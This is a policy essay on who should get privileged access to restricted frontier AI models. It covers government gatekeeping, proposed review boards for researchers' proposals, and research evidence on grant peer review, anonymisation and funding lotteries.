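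Officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December to discuss the administration's newest agreement with developers, an "AI accord" that the companies had signed. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors they hire will presumably need some kind of privileged access. None of the milestones the White House announced deals with access for other researchers.

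### Britain's institute loses its place and gets it back

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests advanced models, and it normally receives them before release. It depends on voluntary agreements with mostly American companies, and this dependence became a problem in September 2026.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had the model. On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep those models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. A senior American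 official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which fits that policy only if American testers had finished with Astra first.

Nobody has said publicly who made the decision about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave the institute no reason, according to a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit carried as *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. British officials quoted in the Financial Times suspected that American technology companies were turning protectionist, while the later reports pointed to the White House.

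The institute got its access back in October. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (Reuters, 2026) cited a Telegraph report that Washington had dropped its request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for getting ministers and technology executives talking. But he was cautious about how long the access would last, saying that when a country relies on someone else's technology, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any ..." (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

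This is a discouraging precedent for everyone else. The institute had money, experience, good security and years of working with these companies, yet it seems to have lost access for reasons unrelated to those strengths. It regained access through a minister and a royal event, neither of which would be available to a university laboratory that lost access in the same way.

### What the EU asks developers to provide

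The European Union asks developers to give outside evaluators access to their models, but doesn't keep a list of approved users. Developers who sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI law, promise those evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it.

The difficulty is the word "appropriate". Charnock and colleagues point out that the Code allows it to mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", without setting out which kinds of access each involves. They propose a reading:

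| Standard in the Code | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Prompts and answers only | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| State of the art | Some internals, such as output probabilities | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| More innovative | Full access to internals, and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

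This is the researchers' interpretation, and a developer could defend a less generous one. Even under the researchers' interpretation, a company that offers only prompt access can say it follows best practice.

The Code also sets only loose requirements for who qualifies. Evaluators must be independent and adequately qualified, but the developer appoints them. For models already on the market, the developer is supposed to publish its criteria for judging evaluators' applications, which is more than the White House has done for its partners. But the developer still writes those criteria, and no particular researcher is entitled to access. The Code also covers only evaluation, so the virologist might qualify as an evaluator to test whether a model could coach an amateur through growing a virus, but the Code would not help her get access for her vaccine project.

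A company's promise to European regulators can't override an order from Washington. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost it within days because of the US export directive, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

### Should a government have this power?

A government can know things that a developer doesn't. Its intelligence agencies may learn that a hostile state is trying to get a model, or that a respectable applicant is a front for such a state. American officials gave the risk of China or Russia acquiring these models as a main reason for the restrictions. A government can also see applications to more than one company. If OpenAI turns away an applicant because of a forged identity, Anthropic may never hear about it, but an office that reviews applications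 for both could warn Anthropic.

A government also has the legal authority to stop a release, while a review board can only advise a company against one. That authority, which only a government has, matters most when a developer gets its own risk assessment wrong. In its June statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", but complained that the directive met none of those conditions.

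The events of June are poor evidence that governments use their knowledge well. According to Anthropic, scientists at CAISI, which is part of the department that issued the directive, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the company's account is accurate, the government had the right experts and still cut off access to Fable 5 worldwide.

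#### Unpublished criteria

Critics complained most about the lack of rules. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, as saying the administration was deciding company by company: "No law. No process. No oversight." *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) reports that at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director with concerns about the administration's moves.

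The government can reasonably keep its tests of the model classified. If it published them, developers could train models to do well on them, and an adversary could learn what worries American officials. These reasons don't apply to the requirements for people who want to use the model. Anthropic publishes what applicants to its cybersecurity programme must show, down to how often they replace their access keys, and it faces many of the same impostors. The government could publish a similar list of requirements without revealing any intelligence.

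#### Exclusion by nationality

Officials can easily check nationality on a passport, and it may help them judge the risk of espionage, but it helps very little in judging a scientist's competence or laboratory security. The June directive treated a British government tester the same as a Chinese intelligence officer, and it let through any American.

Chatham House argues that shutting out allied governments' safety institutes weakens the evidence that everyone, including the United States, would need in a crisis. A flaw that British testers miss because they have no access stays in the model that Americans use. Outside testers may also become less independent as they adapt to the new conditions. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* observes that private evaluators have begun to align their work with national-security bodies, and that they will need more access to evaluate more capable models.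 An evaluator that depends on a government for access has the same reason to keep quiet as one that depends on a developer.

#### Political favour

The administration was in an open dispute with Anthropic when it issued the directive. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March after a disagreement over military uses of its models, and Trump had told federal agencies to stop using them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) noted the odd result that one department considered Anthropic too dangerous for the government to use while another considered it too dangerous for foreigners to use. The dispute had also affected CAISI, the government's own testing body, whose previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. Burns had worked at Anthropic and had given up his shares in it to take the post, but the Washington Post reported that White House officials were worried about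 his ties to the company.

The government treated Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, which kept 20 customers throughout and never had to withdraw a product. That doesn't prove favouritism, because the government had a specific report about Fable 5 and also restricted OpenAI, which was on better terms with the White House. No one has shown that a particular customer was put on a list or kept off one for political reasons.

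Officials will find it hard to rebut the suspicion while the names and criteria stay secret, and the government may soon have a financial interest in these decisions. Quartz reported that Altman confirmed in July that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from some of its decisions about who may use OpenAI's models and how long a competitor's models stay off the market.

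## Could a mixed board judge each research proposal?

The fullest plan for giving outsiders a say in who gets access dates from May 2022, before ChatGPT's release. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, by Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, proposed a Foundation Models Review Board that would read each researcher's proposal and advise the developer whether to grant access. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many tasks.

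Developers were handling access differently at the time. Meta had released a large model openly, OpenAI offered an API, and Google had published only papers about its largest models. Liang and colleagues thought it was a mistake for each company to set its policy alone. One company could harm everybody by releasing an unsafe model, however careful the others were, and companies were rediscovering problems that others had already dealt with. Liang and colleagues accepted that the models of 2022 might not be dangerous enough to justify tight limits, but they wanted a process in place before anyone needed it.

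### How the 2022 board would work

The process has five steps:

1. The developer publishes a call for proposals, listing the models on offer and the research it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a proposal of two or three pages.
3. The board's chairs assign it to at least three members, one of whom represents the developer.
4. The chairs sum up the reviews and recommend that the developer approve, reject or defer the proposal.
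5. The developer makes the final decision and, if it approves, provides the access.

The developer can go against the recommendation, but the wider research community would know. Liang and colleagues expected the reviewers' discussion to sometimes reveal information that changed the developer's mind.

In the proposal, the researcher explains what she wants to find out, why it matters, and what kind of access and how much computing she needs. She also describes the harm her work could do and how she would limit it. Early results from a smaller model help her case. If she has sent the same proposal to another developer, she has to link the two so that the reviewers can coordinate.

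Reviewers judge the scientific merit of the idea, its importance and the quality of the plan for limiting harm. They may give priority to work on safety and bias, though Liang and colleagues admit that importance is subjective. Reviewers can also question the researcher and negotiate, so they might let someone who asks for the weights fine-tune the model through an API instead of refusing the request.

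The board's members need to understand the technology and its effects on society. They should come from universities, industry and civil society, and from a range of institutions and demographic groups. Liang and colleagues thought the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without developers might get little done. They didn't say how many seats each group should have or who would appoint the members.

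The main advantage is that each decision covers one researcher, one purpose, one model and one kind of access at one point in time. The virologist would get a separate judgement on each of her five requests. Liang and colleagues hoped that general norms would develop from many such decisions, much as case law develops from judges' rulings.

The board is based on the way conferences review papers and funders review grant proposals. That kind of review suits a shortage of computing time, when someone has to pick the best projects, provided reviewers can reliably identify them. It is less suited to deciding who can safely use a dangerous model, because a reviewer can't tell from a three-page proposal whether the applicant's identity is forged or her laboratory's computers are secure. A board for the models of 2026 would also need someone to vet applicants.

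The board also wouldn't review everyone who gets access. Liang and colleagues pictured access widening in stages, first to colleagues the developer already trusts, then to people who answer a public call, and finally to everybody. The board would handle only the second stage, so the developer could still choose the first group without review.

### Has anyone tried it?

Nobody seems to have set up the board. Bucknall and Trager still described it as a proposal in October 2023, and so did Harrington and Vermeulen in August 2024. Developers had little reason to start one. Liang and colleagues said it would give them advice, help from outside researchers and relief from sole responsibility for their decisions. But a company can get the first two by hiring testers of its own choosing.

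The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot programme, came closest. Harrington and Vermeulen describe how researchers applied through the National Science Foundation, a public funder, for computing and model access that companies had donated. OpenAI gave up to $1.25 million in credits, $1 million of it for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. Anthropic provided access for ten researchers, but only for projects related to climate change, and it excluded research on its own model, Claude, which is the kind of research a developer has most reason to fear. So the donors decided what applicants could study, even though a public funder handled the applications.

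### Moving the last word away from the developer

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that a multi-stakeholder body choose which researchers get access. Otherwise, an overloaded company might default to people it knew or work that helped its business.

Their main addition to the 2022 design is that the body could also decide how much access researchers get. Otherwise, they warned, researchers have only "independence by permissions", in which they do their own work to a high standard but the developer steers it by deciding what they can see. Researchers may not even know what to ask for, because the developer has little reason to tell them everything it knows or suspects about its model.

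OpenAI's newest programme for outside assessors has this problem. In November 2026 the company announced that four research groups, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would examine its internal models and safety measures. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the article took many of these details from the announcements.

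Seger and colleagues suggested that Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce could take on the role. The Taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which couldn't keep its own access in September 2026 and so would have struggled to secure access for university researchers then.

Bucknall and Trager offered two versions. In one, a board independent of the company's research would weigh the costs and benefits of each project, and more trusted researchers would get more sensitive access. That could stop the company's researchers from blocking their academic rivals, but they and the board might still answer to the same chief executive. In the other, a separate organisation would mediate between developers and researchers, and might also host joint safety research. Bucknall and Trager left open questions about fairness, including what counts as research and who belongs in each tier of access.

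Harrington and Vermeulen went furthest, arguing that developers shouldn't have the final say. They recommended an independent mechanism to vet researchers, hand out subsidised usage and authorise deeper access. Companies could accept it voluntarily, through a public body or an industry-funded organisation. If they refused, a law could require them to take part, with a regulator in charge and independent experts advising it. Harrington and Vermeulen modelled their proposal on the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets vetted researchers request data from large online platforms and gives the platforms only narrow grounds for refusing.

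### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Several newer proposals for deciding who should get access do not use a mixed board. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) outlines schemes for computer security, including one in which developers themselves convene a small group of trusted defenders. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reserves the strongest models for vetted organisations and purposes, and lets people use deliberately limited ones anonymously.

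*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out the most ambitious international plan. A partnership of allied governments and companies, led by the United States, would train its own model on jointly acquired computers. Users in member countries would get access directly from the partnership or through a licensed organisation in their own country. Because the partnership would own the model, nobody would have to force a private developer to share one. But the partnership would first have to build a model good enough that researchers wanted to use it.

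Most of the political effort in 2026 has gone into deciding which models companies may release. In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test them. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reported that independent experts would make up most of its board and AI companies would fund it. Participation would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling in the United States. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes two other options, using the government's testing centre or using private auditors called independent verification organisations, which appear in draft bills in Congress.

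According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the three companies have since made plans for a self-regulatory body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would reportedly certify outside auditors. Certification could become a way of deciding which model testers get access, but it wouldn't cover a biologist who wants to use a model.

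| Proposal | Who sits | Who has the last word on access | Voluntary or compulsory | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review board, Liang and colleagues | Developers, academics, civil society | The developer | Voluntary | Not specified |
| Multi-stakeholder body, Seger and colleagues | Several kinds of interested party | The body, at least on the degree of access | Left open | Left open |
| Company board, Bucknall and Trager | People independent of the company's research | The board | Voluntary | Presumably the company |
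| Third-party organisation, Bucknall and Trager | Left open | Depends on its remit | Voluntary | Left open |
| Independent mechanism, Harrington and Vermeulen | Experts from different research fields | The mechanism | Voluntary at first | The public or the industry |
| The same, backed by law | A regulator with expert advisers | The regulator, with narrow grounds for refusal | Compulsory | Presumably the public |
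| Allied partnership | Governments and companies | The partnership or its national licensees | Voluntary for countries | The members |
| Hassabis's standards body | Mostly independent experts, with industry, government and open-source members | Nobody new, since it tests models | Voluntary, then compulsory | AI companies |

The gaps in the last column matter because a funder can usually withdraw its money. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, argue that a company must not be able to cut an overseer's funding or penalise its members because it dislikes their decisions. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its decisions about social media posts, so they have experience of the problem but also an interest in the reputation of such boards.

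### One proposal before two boards

Suppose the virologist wants to test whether a model could coach an amateur through growing a dangerous virus. She needs a version without the biology safeguards. Last year she published a paper that embarrassed the developer.

Under the 2022 design, she has to wait for the developer to issue a call that offers this version. If it never does, the board has nothing to review. Suppose the developer issues one, and she asks for 400 conversations of about 5,000 tokens each, which would cost $80 at Fable 5.2's price even if every token were output. She attaches results from an older model and promises to publish scores but no transcripts.

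The chairs choose a biosecurity academic, someone from a public health charity and a scientist from the developer. The academic asks who else could read the transcripts. The developer's scientist objects that the transcripts would amount to a manual for growing the virus and that the company already runs similar tests. The virologist agrees to work on the developer's machines and leave every transcript there, and the chairs recommend approval.

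The developer still refuses, citing security. The board publicly reports that the developer went against its advice, and a few journalists ask why. The virologist goes back to using the older model.

Now suppose there is a law like the one Harrington and Vermeulen suggest. She can ask for the version she needs without waiting for a call. The reviewers discuss her proposal as before and reach the same view, but the developer must provide access unless it persuades the regulator that doing so would create a serious security risk. The regulator decides that keeping the transcripts on the developer's machines deals with the risk, so she gets access.

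A researcher who has received access to an AI model may still have to wait for her own institution to permit the work she wants to do with it, a delay that *After the Award* (2026) calls an "authorization gap". Her university's biosafety and data security staff may also want to see the plan, and neither board can approve it for them.

The two boards give different results only when the reviewers say yes and the developer says no. If her security had been poor and the reviewers had turned her down, she would not have got access under either. The binding version does worse when the developer is right to refuse. The developer may know from unpublished tests that the model is far more dangerous than the reviewers realise, and it would then have to convince a regulator of this before a deadline.

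Under the 2022 design, the board's refusals would not be binding, so the developer could give a favoured drug company the same version even after the board advised against it. A law that only required developers to admit approved researchers wouldn't prevent that. The board would need a veto over access that the developer wants to give, including to people who never applied through the board.

### Can publicity make a developer listen?

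An advisory board's power comes from being able to embarrass those who ignore its advice. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes an independent body with the same kind of power but a different job. It would read AI organisations' answers about who controls their systems and publish a view on whether those answers hold up. It couldn't stop an organisation from going ahead without a good answer, but it could make that public. The body would dissolve after two years if no laboratory or investment fund had taken part, which would at least prevent companies from pointing to an overseer that did nothing.

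OpenAI's assessor programme is a recent test of how much publicity can achieve. In September 2026, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In October, METR published a detailed proposal for what a thorough assessment would require. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its November announcement that METR's assessment would be narrower than the proposal described.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, and that they can ask to speak to more employees.

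Publicity probably helped four groups get some access, but not the access that METR had asked for. An unknown virologist would have much less leverage, since few journalists would write about a rejected three-page proposal. Over several years, a board's published record could still show whether a company kept overruling the reviewers on one kind of research, which nobody can check today.

Yoshino and Lemos say that, besides publicity, an overseer needs to make some decisions that bind the company, and that the company should have to reply publicly to the overseer's other recommendations. A required reply would have helped the virologist a little, because the developer would have had to explain why transcripts on its own machines were a security risk.

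### Does a binding board need a law?

A company can bind itself to a board's decisions without waiting for legislation, as Meta did with the Oversight Board. An AI developer could sign a similar charter that gave a board the final say over, for example, 50 research projects a year, with money set aside in advance. But the companies most willing to sign are probably the ones that already treat researchers best. A company that wanted to keep its critics out could decline, and one that had signed could let the arrangement lapse.

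A law would cover every developer in the country that passed it, but it would need an exception for security. Social media platforms rarely argue that they can't share data safely, but AI developers restrict these models because they are dangerous, so they could make that argument against almost every request. The exception could therefore leave the law with little effect. The law would have to say who judges a security claim, and that person would need to see the developer's private test results. A regulator with security-cleared staff could do this more easily than a board of part-time professors and charity workers.

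The law also has to settle who takes the blame. If a regulator orders a developer to admit someone who then misuses the model, the developer can fairly say that it objected. The regulator would have to take on some of the responsibility along with the decision, and if it expects blame, it may become as cautious as the developer was.

National laws also conflict. A European regulator could order an American company to give a researcher in Berlin access, and the US government could forbid it, as its export controls of June 2026 showed.

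### Is review too slow?

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5.1 twelve weeks later, then replaced that with Mythos 5.2 before the end of November. According to Harrington and Vermeulen, OpenAI's programme for giving researchers free credits took four to six weeks to process an application in 2024, even without outside reviewers or negotiation. A board that took six weeks would use up half the time between versions.

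The workload could slow review further. If 600 researchers applied in a year and each application needed three reviews, the board would have to write 1,800. The developers' representatives would write 600 of these, and if the board had 30 other members, each would have to write 40. Harrington and Vermeulen note that few people have the right expertise, so they would give the job to an existing specialist body.

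For many projects the delay does little harm, because researchers can use an old version as long as the developer keeps it available. The virologist's test would still be informative about a three-month-old model, though the developer would have liked the answer sooner. The delay does more harm to a vaccine researcher who wants the strongest model.

The board could also approve a project for a series of models. Harrington and Vermeulen recommend continuing access for work such as monitoring, so that researchers don't need a new proposal each time. But the board would then no longer judge each model separately, which was part of the 2022 design's appeal. A new version might be much better at biology than the one the reviewers had in mind.

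A published threshold could deal with most of that problem. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that a fair government review of new models needs public thresholds and time limits, even if the tests themselves stay classified. A board could apply the same idea to researchers. Existing approvals would carry over to a new version of a model unless that version crossed a stated level of ability in the relevant field, and the developer would have to answer each recommendation within, say, ten working days.

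None of this would be fast enough for an emergency like the one that led to Project Glasswing. In such cases, the developer could act first and the board could review the list of recipients a month later. The early recipients would already have had their advantage by then, but the board could add those the developer had overlooked.

### Could a shared board break competition law?

Bucknall and Trager warned that a third-party organisation would have to avoid violating competition law. Rival companies normally have to decide separately whom to supply. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sat on one board and all turned away the same applicant, this could look like an illegal boycott, especially if the applicant was a start-up that hoped to compete with them. The 2022 design comes close to such joint decisions, because researchers would link their proposals to different developers so that reviewers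 could coordinate. Members could also learn about a rival's unreleased models from the calls and proposals.

The simplest precaution is to let only the developer whose model is involved take part in a case, and to have independent members handle any coordination. Leaving the final decision to each developer makes the board weaker but also legally safer, because three companies that receive the same advice can still reach different decisions.

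Bucknall and Trager also worried that a shared organisation could make it too hard for newcomers to enter AI research and could concentrate more power in the leading companies. A small developer might have to pay for a seat, or accept security rules that its largest competitors had written for themselves. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems from his standards body, and a review board could likewise exempt developers whose models aren't dangerous enough to restrict.

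A board whose decisions were binding would need firmer legal protection. A statute could provide it by authorising the joint decisions and putting a regulator in charge of them. Hassabis's plan and the three companies' plan are both modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which works under government supervision. The companies first wanted federal oversight too, but according to Stan that version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. If their new body decided which outsiders could examine their models, a rejected applicant would have a stronger legal case against it than against a board that answered to a regulator.

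## What does academic grant review show about choosing by panel?

Liang and colleagues modelled their review board partly on the panels that science funders use, which researchers have studied for decades. According to *Registered report protocol*, over 95 per cent of academic medical research funding goes through peer review, in which other researchers judge the proposals. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, which awards more than 80 per cent of its $47.5 billion budget in grants.

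### How the NIH chooses

The NIH publishes calls for proposals on topics it considers important, and researchers can also propose their own topics. It assigns each application to one of roughly 200 panels of outside scientists, known as study sections. Up to three members read the application closely and score it before the panel meets. They consider how important the question is, how sound and original the plan is, and whether the researcher and her laboratory can carry it out.

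The panel drops the weakest 40 to 50 per cent on those first scores alone. At the meeting, the assigned reviewers present each remaining application, the panel discusses it, and every member then scores it privately. The NIH averages the scores and converts the average into a percentile, so an application at the 10th percentile did better than about 90 per cent of the others that panel reviewed. Until 2025, the NIH's institutes mostly funded applications from the best percentile down until the money ran out, at a point known as the funding line.

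Reviewers have to leave the room during the discussion if they work at the applicant's university, have recently collaborated with her or could profit from the grant.

The NIH funded 8,381 of 96,697 applications (9 per cent) at their first review, according to the data behind *Associations of topic-specific peer review outcomes and institute and center award rates*, and the rate ranged from 6 to 15 per cent between institutes. An applicant's chances therefore depended partly on which institute's budget she was competing for. If an access board set aside places for biology or computer security before reviewing proposals, its applicants' chances would similarly depend partly on their field.

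### Would different reviewers choose the same projects?

In 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues recreated the NIH's grant review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications for cancer research. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer together than two scores for different applications. An applicant's result depended more on who read her proposal than on what was in it. But the NIH had eventually funded all 25, some after revision, so the experiment didn't test whether reviewers could tell good proposals from bad ones.

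Reviewers agree more when the proposals vary more, but they still don't agree well. Researchers often measure agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites figures of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), and 0.38 to 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund.

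Reviewers for the European Union's Marie Curie grants were an exception. They agreed closely both before and after discussing the proposals, according to *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework*. That may be partly because most of the proposals were good and got high scores. If one reviewer gives two proposals 91 and 93 out of 100 and another gives them 93 and 91, their scores are close, but they disagree about which proposal is better.

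Panels seem better at rejecting weak proposals than at ranking strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top ones. Those percentages exaggerate the difference, because when few applications pass a threshold, two reviewers will often agree by chance that a particular one fails. The reviewers' scores also differed more for the poorer applications than for the better ones.

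Choosing reviewers differently probably wouldn't help much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found mostly small effects from factors such as reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. Discussion doesn't solve the problem either. The Marie Curie paper notes earlier findings that panel meetings bring members' scores closer together without making the final score more reliable.

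Adding reviewers does help. If one reviewer's score has reliability r, and reviewers' errors are independent, the average of k reviewers' scores has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between two reviewers' scores is 0.3, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.56, and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.81. But with ten reviewers per application, a board that receives 600 applications a year would need 6,000 reviews instead of 1,800.

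### Do better scores lead to better research?

On average, grant reviewers give better scores to proposals that turn out to be more productive. Among 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 7 per cent fewer papers, 15 per cent fewer citations and 14 per cent fewer patents. The comparison controls for field, year, the researchers' earlier publications and grants, and their institutions. Reviewers therefore noticed something about the proposals that they couldn't have learned from a CV. They were especially good at identifying work that later became very highly cited.

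A score is a weak guide to how any one project will turn out. Grants in that data led to 291 citations on average, but a few did extremely well and the typical grant led to far fewer. The standard deviation was 574, while a 15 per cent difference is only about 44 citations. Among applications in the top 20 percentiles, the ranking explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in how productive the projects were. Following the scores helps a funder choosing thousands of projects, but a funder using them to choose between the 12th and the 14th percentile is close to guessing.

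Both results cover only funded projects, since nobody can count the papers a rejected project would have produced. An access board would have the same problem, and citations would be an even worse measure of its success, because a test that finds nothing wrong with a model's safeguards might be worth doing but attract few citations.

### Whose proposals lose out?

Reviewers' errors affect some applicants more than others. In *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* (2011), Donna Ginther and colleagues examined new applications for the NIH's main type of research grant from the 2000 to 2006 fiscal years. The NIH funded 29.3 per cent of applications led by white scientists and 17.1 per cent of those led by Black scientists. A gap of about ten percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for training, employer, earlier awards and publications.

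*Publications as predictors of racial and ethnic differences in NIH research awards* (Ginther, Basner and colleagues, 2018) used better publication data than earlier work and explained more of the racial and ethnic gap in NIH awards. It drew on 2,397 of the short CVs that applicants submit and found that the gap narrowed after accounting for detailed publication histories. The process may still be unfair, because scientists who have had less funding in the past have usually been able to publish less.

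Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold used Sweden's freedom of information law to get the Swedish Medical Research Council's scores for 114 applicants for postdoctoral fellowships in 1995. In a 1997 paper, they found that a woman had to be about 2.5 times as productive as the average man to get the same competence score. Applicants with ties to a committee member also got higher scores than their publications would predict.

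The finding about connections is especially important for an access board because the Swedish council already had a conflict-of-interest rule. Committee members couldn't score applicants they were connected to, so the higher scores came from their colleagues. Similarly, making a developer's representative leave the room might not stop the rest of a review board from favouring the developer's former interns. The study covers one small competition three decades ago. Researchers could do it only because they got the scores, and nobody outside the AI companies can do a similar study of the companies' access programmes.

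Winning a grant early also helps researchers get more funding later. Thijs Bol and colleagues (2018) compared young researchers in the Netherlands who had almost the same review scores but had narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant. Over the next eight years, the winners got more than twice as much funding as the others. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, this happened because winners had more resources to put into further applications and losers stopped competing.

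Privileged access could have the same effect. A researcher who gets a restricted model this year can publish results that nobody without access could have produced, and next year's reviewers will see a stronger record. Someone who missed out by a fraction of a point will look less qualified, even though only the first decision separated them. A board could reduce this effect by reserving some places for people who have never had access.

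### Hiding the applicant's name

Funders can try to reduce bias by hiding who wrote a proposal. *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* describes an NIH test of this on 1,200 applications, 400 from Black scientists and 800 from white scientists. When reviewers saw the normal applications, they gave white scientists better scores. Removing identifying details cut the gap by about half, because white scientists' scores got worse while Black scientists' scores stayed about the same. Some reviewers still guessed who the applicants were.

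The Hubble Space Telescope is a closer comparison for AI access, because its panels ration the use of a scarce instrument. Women who applied for observing time had usually succeeded less often than men. In 2018, the institute that runs Hubble's science programme began hiding applicants' names from reviewers. In the first anonymous round, 8.7 per cent of women's proposals succeeded, compared with 8.0 per cent of men's. Only 40 proposals succeeded, so a few different decisions would have reversed that order, and one round isn't enough to show that anonymity closed the gap.

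Hubble's procedure also checks whether teams can do the work. Reviewers first rank the anonymous proposals, so famous astronomers get no advantage in the ranking. The reviewers then see a separate document about each successful team's expertise and can raise concerns about unqualified teams, which may then lose their places.

An access board could divide the work in the same way. Reviewers would judge the anonymous proposal, while separate staff checked the applicant's identity and security and told the reviewers only whether she had passed. This would help the virologist whose last paper embarrassed the developer, since the developer's representative on the board wouldn't see her name. It would work less well in a small field. If only three laboratories study how models coach amateurs in virology, the representative could probably guess which one had applied.

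### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank the good proposals reliably, they can draw lots among them. This is a partial lottery, because reviewers still reject weak proposals and can accept outstanding ones directly.

Suppose a board receives 100 proposals for 20 places on a restricted model:

1. Reviewers agree that 10 proposals are clearly the best, and those get places.
2. They reject 40 as too weak.
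3. The other 50 are good enough, but reviewers can't reliably rank them. They enter a draw for the remaining 10 places, so each has a 20 per cent chance.

A conventional panel would have ranked those 50 and given the places to numbers 11 to 20. They might have been slightly better on average than researchers chosen by lottery, but number 21 would have had no chance despite being almost as good as number 20. A lottery gives number 21 a reason to try again. Someone who enters five such draws has a 67 per cent chance of winning at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), whereas a panel reviewer who dislikes her topic could turn her down all five times.

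The board would have to vet people before the draw, because if it vetted them afterwards it would be under pressure to let a winner through. If 5 of the 50 failed a security check, the other 45 would each have a 22 per cent chance. The board should not use the draw to settle doubts about whether someone is safe, because a lottery only helps to share out scarce places.

Lotteries don't remove favouritism altogether. A reviewer can still push a friend into the top 10 or a critic into the bottom 40. But the reviewer would have to claim that the proposal was clearly outstanding or clearly inadequate, which is harder to defend than a half-point difference in score.

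Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to award its Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional research. Germany's Volkswagen Foundation tried one for risky projects, and the Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots when proposals near its funding line are too close to separate. In a survey of New Zealand applicants published in 2020, 63 per cent supported the lottery for Explorer Grants and 25 per cent opposed it. Fewer supported lotteries for other kinds of grant, and winners liked the idea more than losers did.

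The British Academy began drawing lots for its small grants in 2022. It has reported more applications and a wider mix of winners by ethnicity and university. This is encouraging, but it comes from comparing the years before and after the change, and other things may have changed too. The trials also provide little evidence on whether the resulting research is better or worse, because that takes years to find out.

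### A public funder with company credits

The closest thing to a grant panel for AI models is still the NSF's National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot, which shares out computing and model access donated by companies. UCR Research Computing's February 2026 guide, *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research*, lists credits for OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face alongside specialised hardware and large computing clusters. In 2025, the NSF invited bids to run an operations centre that would turn the pilot into a lasting programme.

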